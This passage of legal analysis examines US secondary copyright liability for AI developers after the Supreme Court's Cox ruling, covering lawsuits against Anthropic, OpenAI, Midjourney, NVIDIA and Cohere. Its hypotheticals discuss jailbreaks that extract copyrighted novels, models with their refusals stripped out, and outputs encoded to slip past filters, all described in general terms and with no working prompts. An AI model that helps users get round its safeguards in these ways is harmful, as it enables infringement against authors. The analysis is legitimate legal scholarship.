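Within two weeks of *Cox*, the music publishers redirected the contributory claim in their second lawsuit against Anthropic from the company to two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) suggests that they did this to focus on what the two men intended.

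In the original lawsuit, the publishers told Anthropic on 19 April that they would not pursue the contributory and vicarious infringement claims that Judge Lee had allowed six months earlier (Concord Music Group, *Voluntary Dismissal of CI and VI Claims*, 2026). Anthropic was about to move for summary judgment and kept its argument about those claims in the motion anyway. According to Complete Music Update (2026), Anthropic called *Cox* "fatal" to the contributory claim because, it said, there was no evidence that it had encouraged users to generate infringing outputs. The October ruling on safeguards was therefore never tested at trial or on appeal, and its reasoning about knowledge no longer matters much for contributory liability in copyright.

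The dispute over Claude's output to users continued in the second lawsuit. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* reports that much of a later motion by Anthropic concerned lyrics generated in response to prompts.

OpenAI relied on *Cox* in June 2026 when it asked Judge Stein to reject the contributory claims against it. The New York Times, in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), agreed to drop its claim about ChatGPT's users and did not argue that OpenAI or Microsoft had encouraged them to extract articles. It added allegations of inducement and tailoring to try to save a different claim, that Microsoft had helped OpenAI itself infringe.

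On 6 August, Stein refused to let the newspapers add a new contributory infringement claim. As Microsoft quotes him, *Cox* "did not alter the viability" of inducement and tailoring, so the newspapers could have relied on those theories from the beginning. Letting them switch so late would reopen the search for evidence about Microsoft's intent. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* reproduces his orders. He dismissed the material-contribution claims about users "with prejudice", so the *Times* and the *Daily News* newspapers cannot bring them again. He also dismissed Ziff Davis's active claim with prejudice, but dismissed its claims about some newer models, including GPT-5, without prejudice.

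The Center for Investigative Reporting also dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims*, published by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that the Advance Local newspapers dropped theirs too. After Stein's order, the *Times* and the *Daily News* dropped the rest of their contributory claims against Microsoft. A group of book authors refused to drop theirs, so Microsoft asked Stein on 4 September to dismiss it. Their claim concerns the supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI rather than anything users did.

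These withdrawals are strong evidence of how experienced copyright lawyers read *Cox*, but weaker evidence of how a court would treat an AI developer if a claimant resisted. Stein never had to decide whether ChatGPT differs from an internet connection, because OpenAI's motion was moot by the time he ruled. Midjourney, the company behind the image generator, has raised a similar question before a judge in Los Angeles, in a case brought by film and television studios. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) summarises Midjourney's argument that the studios' contributory claim cannot survive *Cox*, partly because there is no evidence that the company encouraged users to produce copyrighted material.

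### Grecco v. Twitter and the ignored notices

On 31 March 2026, six days after *Cox*, however, one federal judge in California allowed a photographer's claims against Twitter, now X, for direct, contributory and vicarious infringement to proceed. The photographer, Michael Grecco, alleged that Twitter had ignored his requests to remove copies of 111 copyrighted works that users had posted. The judge applied the older test, reasoning that Twitter knew of the infringement and could have taken the simple measure of removing the pictures. In a footnote, she distinguished *Cox* on the grounds that Twitter had received specific notices and done nothing, and that Grecco had called its conduct wilful.

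Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, is scathing about the footnote. He suspects that the judge had written most of her opinion before *Cox* came out, and he points out that Cox had also received plenty of notices. He slightly overstates the point in saying that Cox took no action, since it sent warnings and suspended accounts. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* takes the main lesson of the ruling to be that a company with an active compliance programme is in a better position than one that allegedly did nothing.

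The distinction has some basis in *Cox*, because the Supreme Court mentioned the warnings when it explained why Cox had not induced infringement. But the judge in *Grecco* held that failing to remove the photographs did not show an aim of promoting infringement, which ruled out inducement. She did not find that Twitter was tailored to infringement either. That left only knowledge and inaction, which cannot support contributory liability under *Cox*, so that part of her ruling seems unlikely to survive an appeal.

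Later rulings give *Grecco* limited support. In May 2026 another California court allowed a contributory claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA, but on the basis that some of NVIDIA's software allegedly had no lawful use, which is one of the two grounds for liability that *Cox* preserved. In July a court relied on *Cox* to dismiss a contributory claim against eBay. Goldman cautions in *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* that the claimant had no lawyer and that eBay had honoured the notices it received, so eBay would probably have won under the older test too.

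*Grecco* also held that Twitter might have infringed directly by leaving the pictures up after it knew about them. If other courts agreed, a claimant could avoid *Cox* by suing a company for direct infringement when it failed to act. In June, however, a different federal court in California rejected a similar argument against YouTube.

### A known jailbreak in case A

Suppose the developer in case A already knew about the jailbreak. Its testers had used it months earlier to extract the same novel, and the company had not yet fixed it.

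Before *Cox*, the novelist would have had a decent claim in New York, where the test results would have given the developer ample reason to investigate what users were doing. In California, she would have argued that the developer knew her book was available through its system, and the developer could have replied that it knew of no user who had obtained it. They would also have disagreed about whether the developer had a simple way to prevent this. Making a model resist a whole style of jailbreak can be difficult, but blocking long passages from one known book is probably not.

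Under *Cox*, the novelist's contributory claim fails on these facts, because the developer did not encourage the user and the model has many lawful uses. The result should be the same even if the developer left the jailbreak unfixed because a stricter filter would have annoyed paying customers. The Fourth Circuit thought the jury had evidence that Cox kept serving infringers to avoid losing revenue, and Cox still won. The test results might help the novelist in other ways, for instance as evidence of wilfulness if she could prove that the developer infringed directly.

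After Cox, a developer can look for jailbreaks more safely, because knowing about them no longer creates contributory liability in copyright by itself. But the rule gives the developer no reason to fix them. Justice Sotomayor made the same complaint about internet providers, saying they could now serve every infringer "without lifting a finger".

The developer would run more risk if the novelist had first sent it a letter naming the book and enclosing the jailbreak, and it had ignored her. *Cox* should still protect it, and it has a better excuse than Twitter had, because there is no posted copy to take down, only an output that might recur. But a court that disliked *Cox* would be most likely to follow *Grecco* if the developer had ignored such a letter. The developer could avoid that position fairly easily by answering the letter and adding the novel to its output filter.

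## Encouraging misuse, and products good for nothing else

Since *Cox*, the novelist in case A can win a contributory claim only by showing that the developer induced infringement or tailored its product to infringement. The inducement rule comes from *Grokster* and the tailoring rule from the Betamax case. Neither case involved a product designed to stop its users from infringing, as a chatbot with safeguards is.

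### The evidence in Grokster

Grokster and another company, StreamCast, gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. The Ninth Circuit had cleared both companies, because the software had lawful uses and the companies did not learn of particular infringements in time to stop them. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that the Betamax rule only prevents courts from inferring a bad purpose from a product's design or sale, so a company can still lose if other evidence shows that purpose.

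There was plenty of other evidence. Both companies tried to attract former users of Napster, which was losing its own copyright case. Articles sent to users promoted the software's ability to find "popular copyrighted music", according to X Corp.'s *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Renewed Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief in a case music publishers brought against the social network X. The companies made money by showing advertisements to users, so heavier use brought in more revenue, and most of the use was infringing. Neither company had tried to develop a filter.

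The appeal to Napster's users was the most important evidence of intent. The Court said that the revenue model would not prove intent by itself, which is sensible, since most businesses earn more when people use their product more. In footnote 12, discussed below, it said something similar about the lack of filters.

Most AI developers are in a better position than Grokster was, because they have filters and charge the same monthly subscription whether a customer extracts novels or drafts emails. A claimant will therefore look mainly for statements encouraging infringement. These can include statements the public never saw, because the Court counted StreamCast's internal advertising plans against it whether or not the advertisements ran. The nearest modern equivalent of courting Napster's users might be advertising to people who have just left a stricter chatbot because it would not give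 them copyrighted books.

### Weak safeguards and filters switched off

Footnote 12 of *Grokster* is probably the most useful passage in the case for a developer whose model someone has jailbroken. Under it, a court cannot hold a company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if there is no other evidence of intent and the product has substantial lawful uses. A missing filter can still strengthen a case that has other evidence of encouragement.

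*Cox* reinforced it, and later rulings have followed. X Corp. quotes *Cengage v. Google*, a New York decision of May 2026, in which the court held that an ineffective policy against repeat infringers does not show inducement, whether the policy is badly designed or badly enforced. It also quotes *Hikma v. Amarin*, a June 2026 patent case in which the Supreme Court said inducement requires "affirmative, as opposed to passive, steps". The music publishers had alleged that X let paying users collect three more strikes than other users before suspension, and X replied that this leniency was still inaction.

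*Lee v. SBS* extends the same reasoning to material that a company knowingly leaves up. Lee, who owns music copyrights, complained about karaoke machines for sale on eBay that allegedly contained his songs. eBay removed the listings he reported, but he also wanted it to block similar ones. In July 2026, the court held that knowingly leaving listings active was not inducement. In August, Goldman reports, the court dismissed Lee's claim that YouTube had removed infringing videos only selectively. A developer that patches some jailbreaks and leaves others is in much the same position as YouTube.

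The law is less clear when a developer builds a working filter and then turns it off. In a 2011 case about LimeWire, another file-sharing program, a New York court treated the company's decision to leave its filter off by default as evidence that it meant to foster infringement. But the court had plenty of other evidence, and it ruled long before *Cox*. X would presumably call a disabled filter one more failure to prevent infringement. Still, switching off a working safeguard is a deliberate act, and emails explaining the decision could be more damaging evidence against the developer than the decision itself.

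Hostility to copyright law does not prove inducement either. Cox won even though its head of copyright enforcement had emailed his team "F the dmca!!!" (the Digital Millennium Copyright Act). X relied on that result to defend public remarks by its owner, Elon Musk, who had called "overzealous" use of the same statute "a plague on humanity". Both men were complaining about copyright enforcement without telling customers to infringe.

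X Corp. also argues that nearly every successful inducement claim has involved a file-sharing service on which infringing files made up at least 90% of the traffic, while claims against Google, Visa and Uber failed. This pattern exists, but it may not last. Until March 2026, claimants suing an ordinary company could rely on material contribution, which was easier to prove, so they had little reason to test the limits of inducement.

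### Advertising an AI model

*Advance Local Media v. Cohere* is the most developed ruling on whether an AI company induced infringement through its advertising. News and magazine publishers sued Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, over answers that allegedly copied their articles. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon let the inducement claim proceed. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* quotes the marketing she relied on. Cohere had promoted its Command models as a way to "access the latest news about trends and competitors", and its free demonstration opened with a pre-filled request to summarise recent technology news.

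Cohere objected that telling people they can keep up with the news does not encourage them to infringe. This objection has force, because nobody owns the facts in a news story and a summary in fresh words is usually lawful. McMahon answered that the publishers were alleging more than a slogan. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, they alleged that Cohere had deliberately programmed its models to fetch copies of the articles and deliver them to users. The advertisements look harmless unless the publishers can prove this, in which case Cohere was inviting customers to use a product built to copy articles.

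The ruling came four months before *Cox* and also allowed a material-contribution theory that no longer exists, but the inducement part applied the *Grokster* test, which *Cox* preserved. No court appears to have ruled on the inducement claim since, so it is unknown whether the marketing would be enough to prove inducement once a judge had all the evidence.

*Cohere* would help a claimant less if the copying required a jailbreak. Cohere said the publishers' investigators had broken its terms of use to obtain their examples, and McMahon did not think this mattered so early in the case. Chat GPT Is Eating the World expects the alleged breach to matter a lot at trial, because it bears on whether the company's guardrails work. It also bears on what the advertising encouraged. Inviting users to ask about the news does not encourage them to get round a refusal, so a claimant would need to connect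 what the company promoted with what the jailbreaker did.

A court was more sceptical in *Eight Mile Style v. Meta*, decided in 2026 after *Cox*. The owners of 243 songs, many recorded by Eminem, sued over the music libraries and video tools on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the court dismissed the inducement claim because inducement is a way of proving the intent that contributory infringement requires, rather than a separate claim.

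That part of the ruling mostly affects how lawyers organise a complaint, but the part on contributory infringement matters more. The court found no plausible allegation that any user had infringed these songs with Meta's tools, and added that encouraging people to use features with substantial lawful uses does not amount to encouraging infringement. On that view, telling users to "ask our model anything" does not encourage infringement. *Cohere* is hard to reconcile with this if the publishers can point only to its marketing, but the two are consistent if Cohere did build its product to deliver copied articles.

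### The Midjourney motion

The litigation against Midjourney may show how courts apply the inducement rule after *Cox* when users obtain allegedly infringing pictures from a model. Disney and Universal sued the company in June 2025 for direct and secondary infringement, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) notes that these suits focus on the pictures users obtain, whereas most earlier copyright suits against AI developers focused on training.

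Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim in July 2026. It was copying a strategy that had worked for OpenAI, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* points out. Midjourney mainly argued that the studios had alleged no affirmative encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026).

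Unlike *The New York Times* in its case against OpenAI, the studios opposed Midjourney's motion. They argued in August that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*, a decision about internet providers, and that the decision leaves room for claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. They called their complaints "replete with allegations showing Midjourney's intent to facilitate widespread copyright infringement" (quoted in MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026)). They also said Midjourney had ignored their theory of vicarious liability in its motion.

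Midjourney replied that the studios were relying on bare conclusions, unreasonable inferences and the conduct of third parties, and that these did not amount to the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement that the Supreme Court requires (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026). The motion was still pending before Judge John Kronstadt in mid-October (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026).

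The studios are right that *Cox* leaves inducement liability intact, and Midjourney is right that inducement requires more than a product that readily draws Darth Vader. The outcome probably depends on who did the promoting. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* compares Midjourney with the Betamax and also describes Midjourney's Explore page, a public gallery of generated pictures. If the company picked out pictures of famous characters to attract subscribers, its conduct would resemble that of a film-sharing site the Ninth Circuit held liable in 2013, partly because the site featured a list of popular films and invited users to upload them. If the gallery merely displays whatever users make, Midjourney has a better argument that any encouragement came from somebody else.

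### The Betamax rule

The second route does not require encouragement. In the Betamax case, film studios sued Sony because its video recorder let people copy television programmes at home. The Supreme Court relied on a rule from patent law that a patent owner generally can't stop the sale of an ordinary article just because infringers find it useful. Otherwise the owner could control the sale of goods that the patent does not cover. The Court applied the same idea to copyright and held that selling a copying machine is not contributory infringement if the machine is capable of substantial lawful uses.

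The test is easy to pass because a product need only be capable of substantial lawful use, and its lawful uses need not outnumber the unlawful ones. In his *Grokster* concurrence, Justice Breyer noted that about 9% of the recording in the Betamax case was authorised, and he thought a similar share of lawful files would have been enough for Grokster's software. Justice Ginsburg disagreed, and the Court decided the case on inducement without settling the point. Under *Cox*, only a product that fails this test counts as tailored to infringement.

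A general-purpose chatbot easily passes this test, so a claimant using this route has to persuade the court to look at only part of the chatbot.

### NVIDIA's scripts

The authors suing NVIDIA did this in *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*. NVIDIA offers a software toolkit, the NeMo Megatron Framework, that companies use to build language models. The authors alleged that the toolkit included scripts, or small programs, for downloading a dataset called The Pile and preparing it for training. The Pile contained Books3, a collection of pirated books.

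NVIDIA (2026), in a brief on *Cox*, argued that the toolkit was a general-purpose platform with substantial lawful uses. It said that it had not encouraged anyone to infringe, and that the authors were therefore really complaining about its failure to stop customers from downloading The Pile. NVIDIA would probably have won if the judge had accepted that the toolkit was the right thing to assess.

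On 5 May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar instead assessed the scripts and found it plausible that they had no purpose except to speed up infringement. He distinguished them from the recorder in the Betamax case and the internet service in *Cox*. He also let the authors' inducement claim proceed. NVIDIA had argued that inducement requires advertising or promotion, but Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that the judge treated advertising as only one way to induce infringement, and writing and distributing the code as possibly another.

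Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) cautions that the authors suing NVIDIA still have to prove that it designed the scripts with infringement in mind and that The Pile contained their books. Evidence about the dataset may also help NVIDIA. The Pile included Wikipedia and plenty of other text besides books, so a customer could have wanted it for reasons unrelated to Books3. Whether the scripts had a lawful use might then depend on whether a customer could leave the books out.

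If a judge divides a product into small enough parts, there may always be one that only infringers need. But dividing up the Betamax would not have changed the result, because the same record button made both lawful and unlawful copies of programmes. NVIDIA's scripts were easier to isolate because the company had written them for one dataset and the rest of the toolkit would work without them.

### What a court chooses to judge

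The same choice comes up throughout an AI product. A chatbot with many lawful uses might have a button labelled "continue this book to the end", which has far fewer, though using it on *Frankenstein* would be lawful because the book is out of copyright. A company could also fine-tune a model, or train it further on a small set of examples, until it reproduces one living author's novels. The original model would still have its general uses, but the new version would have very few uses that the author would have to tolerate.

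It is harder to say what a product is for when different companies do different parts of the training. Yew and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Break It Till You Make It*, imagine a company that trains a general music model on recordings including Ariana Grande's. A second company fine-tunes it to complete melodies, using only music in the public domain, and the finished system produces something very close to "Thank U, Next". The purpose would be obvious if a single company had set out to build an Ariana Grande generator, but here neither company's contribution reveals that purpose.

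Yew and Hadfield-Menell would give developers a duty of care towards authors, including a duty to evaluate how others use their models. Contributory copyright liability imposes no such duty after *Cox*, so a claimant has to find a component whose only use is infringing and a defendant who supplied it.

Although a jailbreak tool is made to defeat safeguards, the Betamax test depends on whether it has non-infringing uses, and safeguards block lawful requests too. A general jailbreak might help one user extract a novel and another write a gruesome but original short story. Its seller is more likely to be liable for inducement, because he has to tell customers what the tool is for. A tool that only extracts books from models is closer to failing the Betamax test, although researchers such as Ahmed and colleagues have a good reason to use one.

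### Five invented products

The first example is a general chatbot with a jailbreak that its developer knows about and has not fixed. The contributory claim fails, as it did when the developer in case A knew of the jailbreak. *Nazemian* does not help the claimant much, because NVIDIA supplied the scripts in that case. Here a stranger wrote the jailbreak, so the developer has no separate component of its own for a court to assess.

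A model advertised as "uncensored" is a closer case. The word could refer to frank medical answers, crude jokes or political opinions, none of which infringes copyright, and *Eight Mile Style* suggests that a court should not read it as an invitation to infringe. The case against the developer is much stronger if the advertisement adds that the model will give you any bestseller for free, or if the developer posts the advertisement on a forum where people trade pirated books. A claimant might cite *Cohere* to argue that vaguer language is enough, but would still need an allegation similar to the one in that case, that Cohere programmed its models to deliver copies.

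Suppose instead that a developer's employee posts a jailbreak prompt in the company's support forum to help a customer who complains that the model stopped halfway through a novel. The novelist then has a strong inducement claim. According to X Corp., technical help for infringing users was part of the evidence against LimeWire, and here the help is directed at a particular infringement. The company's written policy against piracy would be a weak defence unless the company could show that the employee acted without authority. Publishing the same prompt in a security paper so that other developers can block it is different, even though some readers will misuse it. Employees who share prompts privately to test the model are not encouraging users.

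The fourth product is an open-weight model that somebody has altered to remove its refusals. The original developer is fairly safe from liability, provided that it did not promote the alteration. The person who altered the model has less protection, though more than one might expect. A model without refusals can still write code and answer questions, so the model as a whole passes the Betamax test. If a court followed *Nazemian* and looked only at the alteration, the claimant would still have to show that removing the refusals served only infringement, which would be difficult because refusals also block some lawful requests. The wording of the download page may therefore decide the case, because "now recites full novels" clearly promotes infringement, while "no more refusals" could also refer to lawful uses.

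The last is an app that only undresses people in photographs. Using it takes no jailbreak, because the app has no refusal to get past. It seems the clearest example of a product good for nothing else, yet it could pass the copyright test. A user who uploads a photograph he took himself usually owns the copyright in it, so altering it infringes nobody's copyright, however badly it wrongs the person pictured. The app would be at greater legal risk if it were built to work on other people's published photographs, because the photographer could sue. The victim could also sue if she took the picture herself, as with a selfie. Otherwise, she needs a law that protects the person pictured.

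### Sellers who keep no tie to their users

Before *Cox*, the Betamax rule seemed, oddly, to favour AI developers that had no continuing contact with their users. Unlike Sony, a company that runs a chatbot keeps dealing with its users, and that contact could then count against it. When Judge Stein let the *Times*'s contributory claim proceed in 2025, he distinguished the Betamax case partly on the ground that OpenAI and Microsoft had an ongoing relationship with users. A developer that published its model's parameters and had no further dealings with users could argue that it was more like Sony.

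The rule can be criticised for rewarding developers that give up control of their models. A developer that keeps control can add a filter after discovering a jailbreak, but may face liability because it could have acted sooner, while one that gives up control is protected because it can do nothing about the same jailbreak. An alternative test, borrowed from product liability, would make liability depend on whether a reasonable change to the developer's design or procedures could have reduced infringement without making the model much less useful. Testing, filters and the removal of repeat offenders would then help a developer's defence. However, courts would have to decide what was reasonable in a fast-moving field, and developers might worry that each new safeguard would become the minimum for everyone.

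*Cox* removes most of this difference for contributory liability. Cox billed its subscribers every month and could disconnect them at any time, so it had the continuing relationship that Sony lacked, but it still won. The same test now applies to hosted and open-weight models, and under it a continuing relationship with users does not show an intent that they infringe. In that sense, *Cox* answers the complaint that the law punishes developers for keeping control.

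It does so by requiring less of the developer that keeps control, though, so the law still gives that developer no credit for using its control well. *Cox* also leaves in place the advantage of giving up control in vicarious liability, where a claimant has to prove that the company could supervise the infringer. The developer of a hosted chatbot can supervise users far more easily than a developer whose model runs on a stranger's computer.

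## Control and profit: vicarious liability

A developer can be vicariously liable for a user's infringement without wanting it or knowing about it. The novelist in case A has to prove that the user infringed, that the developer had the right and ability to supervise the user, and that the developer profited directly from the infringement.

The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024) explains that the doctrine grew out of the rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs. An employer can be liable for an act it knew nothing about, because it directs the work and takes the profit. Courts later extended this reasoning to other relationships. In 1963 the Second Circuit held a department store liable when another business sold bootleg records inside its shops, because the store could supervise the seller and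 took a percentage of every sale. The court contrasted a landlord, who charges a fixed rent and does not supervise his tenants, with the owner of a dance hall, who controls the premises and gains customers when the band plays infringing songs. The developer of a hosted model has at least as much control as the dance hall's owner, but often charges a fee closer to a fixed rent.

Vicarious liability is broader in copyright law than in ordinary tort law, which usually requires a relationship such as employment. A chatbot's users don't work for its developer, so the tort version is of little use to the person pictured in case B or the hacked company in case C.

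*Cox* did not change vicarious liability. Sony asked the Supreme Court to review the Fourth Circuit's rejection of its vicarious claim, but the Court declined. The US Department of Justice, in a brief on the case, described the question as whether vicarious liability requires proof that the defendant gained financially from the acts of infringement. A refusal to review sets no precedent, so the Fourth Circuit's answer binds only the federal courts in its region, and most of the AI cases are in California and New York. AI developers may still quote Justice Thomas's reluctance to expand secondary liability, but the novelist would be asking a court to apply an existing doctrine, which Thomas listed as one of its two recognised kinds.

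### The power to stop a user

A developer that hosts its own model can log conversations, filter outputs and close accounts, and its terms of use normally reserve the right to do so. When Anthropic tried to have the music publishers' vicarious claim dismissed in 2025, it did not dispute control and argued only about financial benefit.

Other defendants have disputed control and lost, at least at the first stage of a lawsuit. In *Eight Mile Style*, decided after *Cox*, the court accepted that Meta could supervise its users because the complaint said it had the power to "stop or limit" the infringement, as Loeb & Loeb report. Loeb & Loeb's *Rearden v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp* (2025) describes a claim that Disney was liable for a contractor's use of MOVA, a technology for capturing actors' faces. Disney said its contracts gave it no legal right to stop the infringement, but the court found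 control plausible because Disney had an unrestricted right to cancel them. The vicarious claim survived even though a theory based on Disney's state of mind, that it had been wilfully blind to the infringement, failed.

Disney is now on the other side of this argument. IPWatchdog's *Disney and Others Allege Chinese AI Company's Copyright Infringement is 'Willful'* (2025) reports on a complaint by Disney and other studios against MiniMax, the company behind the Hailuo video generator. The studios pointed out that MiniMax already filtered violence and nudity, and inferred that it could filter their characters too. Safeguards that help a developer disprove intent in a contributory claim therefore help a plaintiff prove control in a vicarious one. But a developer would gain little by removing them, because it would still have the power to filter.

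After a successful jailbreak, the developer will argue that it had no ability to stop this user, since it tried and failed. The novelist will reply that the law is concerned with whether the developer has the power to stop users, and that one failure does not prove it lacks that power.

The file-sharing cases mostly support the novelist. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit found that Napster had enough control because it could block users and search its own index for the names of infringing files. To avoid liability, Napster had to use that power fully. But the court accepted that the system's design limited that power, and the system did not examine the music inside the files. Napster then installed a better filter, which still let some songs through. The trial judge ordered Napster to keep file transfers switched off, and in 2002 the Ninth Circuit upheld the order, reasoning that Napster had to do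 everything feasible to block the works that copyright owners had reported.

Napster's imperfect filter did not excuse it, but a requirement to do "everything feasible" is still less than a requirement to prevent all infringement. The Supreme Court said in *Grokster* that a defendant infringes vicariously by profiting from infringement "while declining to exercise a right to stop or limit it", and the Northern District of California quoted those words in the Anthropic case. A developer that used every workable safeguard and was still defeated by a new jailbreak has a good argument that it did not decline to exercise that right. However, the doctrine comes from employment, where even a careful employer is liable for its employees' wrongs. No court seems to have settled whether the developer's argument succeeds for an AI model.

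The developer in case A might lose even on the more generous reading. A jailbreak that defeats refusal training does not show that the developer was unable to block the novel if an output filter would have recognised long passages from it. The developer's position is better if the user got the model to disguise the text, for instance in a simple code, and no practical filter would have caught it.

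### Flat subscriptions and fees per use

Courts have treated only some ways of making money as a direct financial benefit. The first five cases below come from the Fourth Circuit's opinion. The rulings on Anthropic and Meta concern only what the claimants alleged.

| Defendant | How it stood to gain | Direct benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Department store (1963) | A percentage of every record sold | Yes |
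| Swap meet (1996) | Admission, parking and refreshments bought by people who came for pirated recordings | Yes, as alleged |
| Napster (2001) | More users, on whom its future revenue depended | Yes |
| AOL (2004) | Subscriptions | No, without evidence that infringement won or kept subscribers |
| Cox (2024) | Flat monthly fees | No |
| Anthropic (2025) | A fee for each request and each output | Yes, as alleged |
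| Meta (2026) | Advertising, sponsored posts and subscriptions | No, as alleged |

The Fourth Circuit looked for a causal link between the infringement and Cox's profit. The trial judge had found one because Cox kept infringers as customers so that they would go on paying. One employee who proposed giving a subscriber another chance had written, "He pays 317.63 a month." The appeals court disagreed. Cox would have collected the same fees if every subscriber had stopped infringing, so it profited from selling internet access rather than from the infringement.

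Sony also tried to show that the chance to infringe attracted customers to Cox. About 13% of the traffic on Cox's network was peer-to-peer, and over 99% of that was infringing. Households with 20 or more infringement notices paid more per month, on average, than those with one or two. The court answered that people need the internet for many reasons and may pay for a faster connection to stream films lawfully or because several people share the connection. Sony had no evidence that anyone had chosen Cox to infringe.

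Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Internet Access Providers Can Be Contributorily Liable for Subscribers' Infringements* criticises the requirement that the benefit "flow directly" from infringement as having no clear meaning, and reads it to mean that attracting users will not be enough. The criticism is fair, but that reading goes further than the opinion, in which the court accepts that a company can profit from infringement that attracts customers or gets them to pay more.

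Judge Lee reached a different result on Anthropic's fees. In March 2025 she found that the publishers had adequately alleged a direct benefit, because Anthropic was paid for each prompt to Claude and again for each output. Loeb & Loeb explain that she still dismissed the vicarious claim for lack of an infringing user. In October she kept her view of the fees and let the amended claim proceed.

Anthropic objected that this described an interest in infringement generally, rather than in copies of these publishers' songs. The department store took the same percentage on lawful records as on bootlegs, and it was still liable because each infringing sale brought in money of its own. Usage fees work in the same way, even if a request for lyrics earns Anthropic no more than a request for a recipe. Ahmed and colleagues paid for each request when they extracted a Harry Potter novel from Claude. If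 they had stopped, the charges would have stopped too, whereas a Cox subscriber who stopped infringing would still have been billed.

Lee's other reason, that the lyrics plausibly drew customers to Claude, was weaker. She relied partly on the publishers' claim that Claude owed its popularity to a body of text that included the lyrics. By that reasoning, almost anything in the training data could count as a draw. The court in *Eight Mile Style* more strictly required a plausible link between the Eminem songs in particular and Meta's income, which could have come from many other sources.

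A chatbot subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee looks more like a customer of Cox. The novelist would then need evidence that people subscribed because they could get copyrighted books. The jailbreak makes this harder to show, because people rarely subscribe for something the product refuses to do, unless the refusal is widely known to be easy to get round. The best evidence might be the developer's own figures. The AOL court looked for customers who cancelled once the infringing material had gone, so a jump in cancellations after a developer blocked a popular jailbreak could count against the developer.

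The developer's liability for the same jailbreak and the same novel may therefore depend on the user's payment plan. That is hard to justify as policy, since the plan affects neither the novelist's loss nor how easily the developer could have prevented it.

### The claim the publishers gave up

The publishers dropped their vicarious claim before anyone could test it against evidence. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026), filed on 20 April, also drops the contributory claim and gives no reason for either. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *On same day Anthropic's summary judgment motion is due* (2026) suggests that *Cox* might be the reason, but notes that the decision was almost a month old by then.

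The notice was not enough, because the rule the publishers relied on allows a party to dismiss a whole lawsuit but not single claims. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026), Lee told the two sides to agree on a withdrawal or litigate an amendment to the complaint. She said the vicarious claim in the publishers' second lawsuit used "nearly verbatim allegations" and told the parties to discuss dropping it with prejudice as well. The publishers dropped that claim in May, but without prejudice, so they can bring it again.

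Wieduwilt, in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*, attributes both withdrawals to *Cox*. That is a good explanation for dropping the contributory claim, but a poor one for dropping the vicarious claim, because *Cox* did not change the test for vicarious liability. It is at least as plausible that the publishers had too few infringing users to point to. Since January 2025, a court-approved agreement had required Anthropic to maintain its guardrails against reproducing lyrics. In August 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide, Anthropic said that the second complaint, which covers about 21,000 works, "lacks even a single example of any allegedly infringing output". A judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei in that lawsuit but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For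 Now*. If the publishers could not find users who had obtained their lyrics, they had no vicarious claim, regardless of how Anthropic charged for Claude.

### The claim against Midjourney

The film studios have kept their vicarious claims against Midjourney. Warner Bros. pleads secondary liability as a fallback in case the court decides that users made the infringing pictures, according to JD Supra's *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations*. MLex reports that the studios argue Midjourney's motion for judgment under *Cox* does not cover these claims. The studios appear to be right, because Mealey's describes it as a motion for partial judgment on the contributory claim, and a lack of encouragement is no defence to vicarious liability. Midjourney could therefore win the motion and still face a trial over control and profit.

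Midjourney's earlier response to Disney and Universal suggests how it would defend itself. According to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025), the company said that its terms forbid infringement, that it cannot know which users are infringing because there are lawful reasons to draw famous characters, and that the studios should have sent takedown requests for specific pictures. Not knowing who is infringing is no defence to a vicarious claim, and terms that let a company act against infringers are evidence of its right to supervise them.

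Midjourney's denial that it profits from the alleged infringement is more promising. Brooklyn Law School put Midjourney's revenue at about $300 million in 2024, but under the Fourth Circuit's approach that figure doesn't show profit from infringement unless the studios connect it to their characters. That connection would be easier to prove against MiniMax, which allegedly advertised Hailuo with pictures of the studios' superheroes and paid Instagram users to do the same. A company that advertises this way can hardly deny that the characters attract customers.

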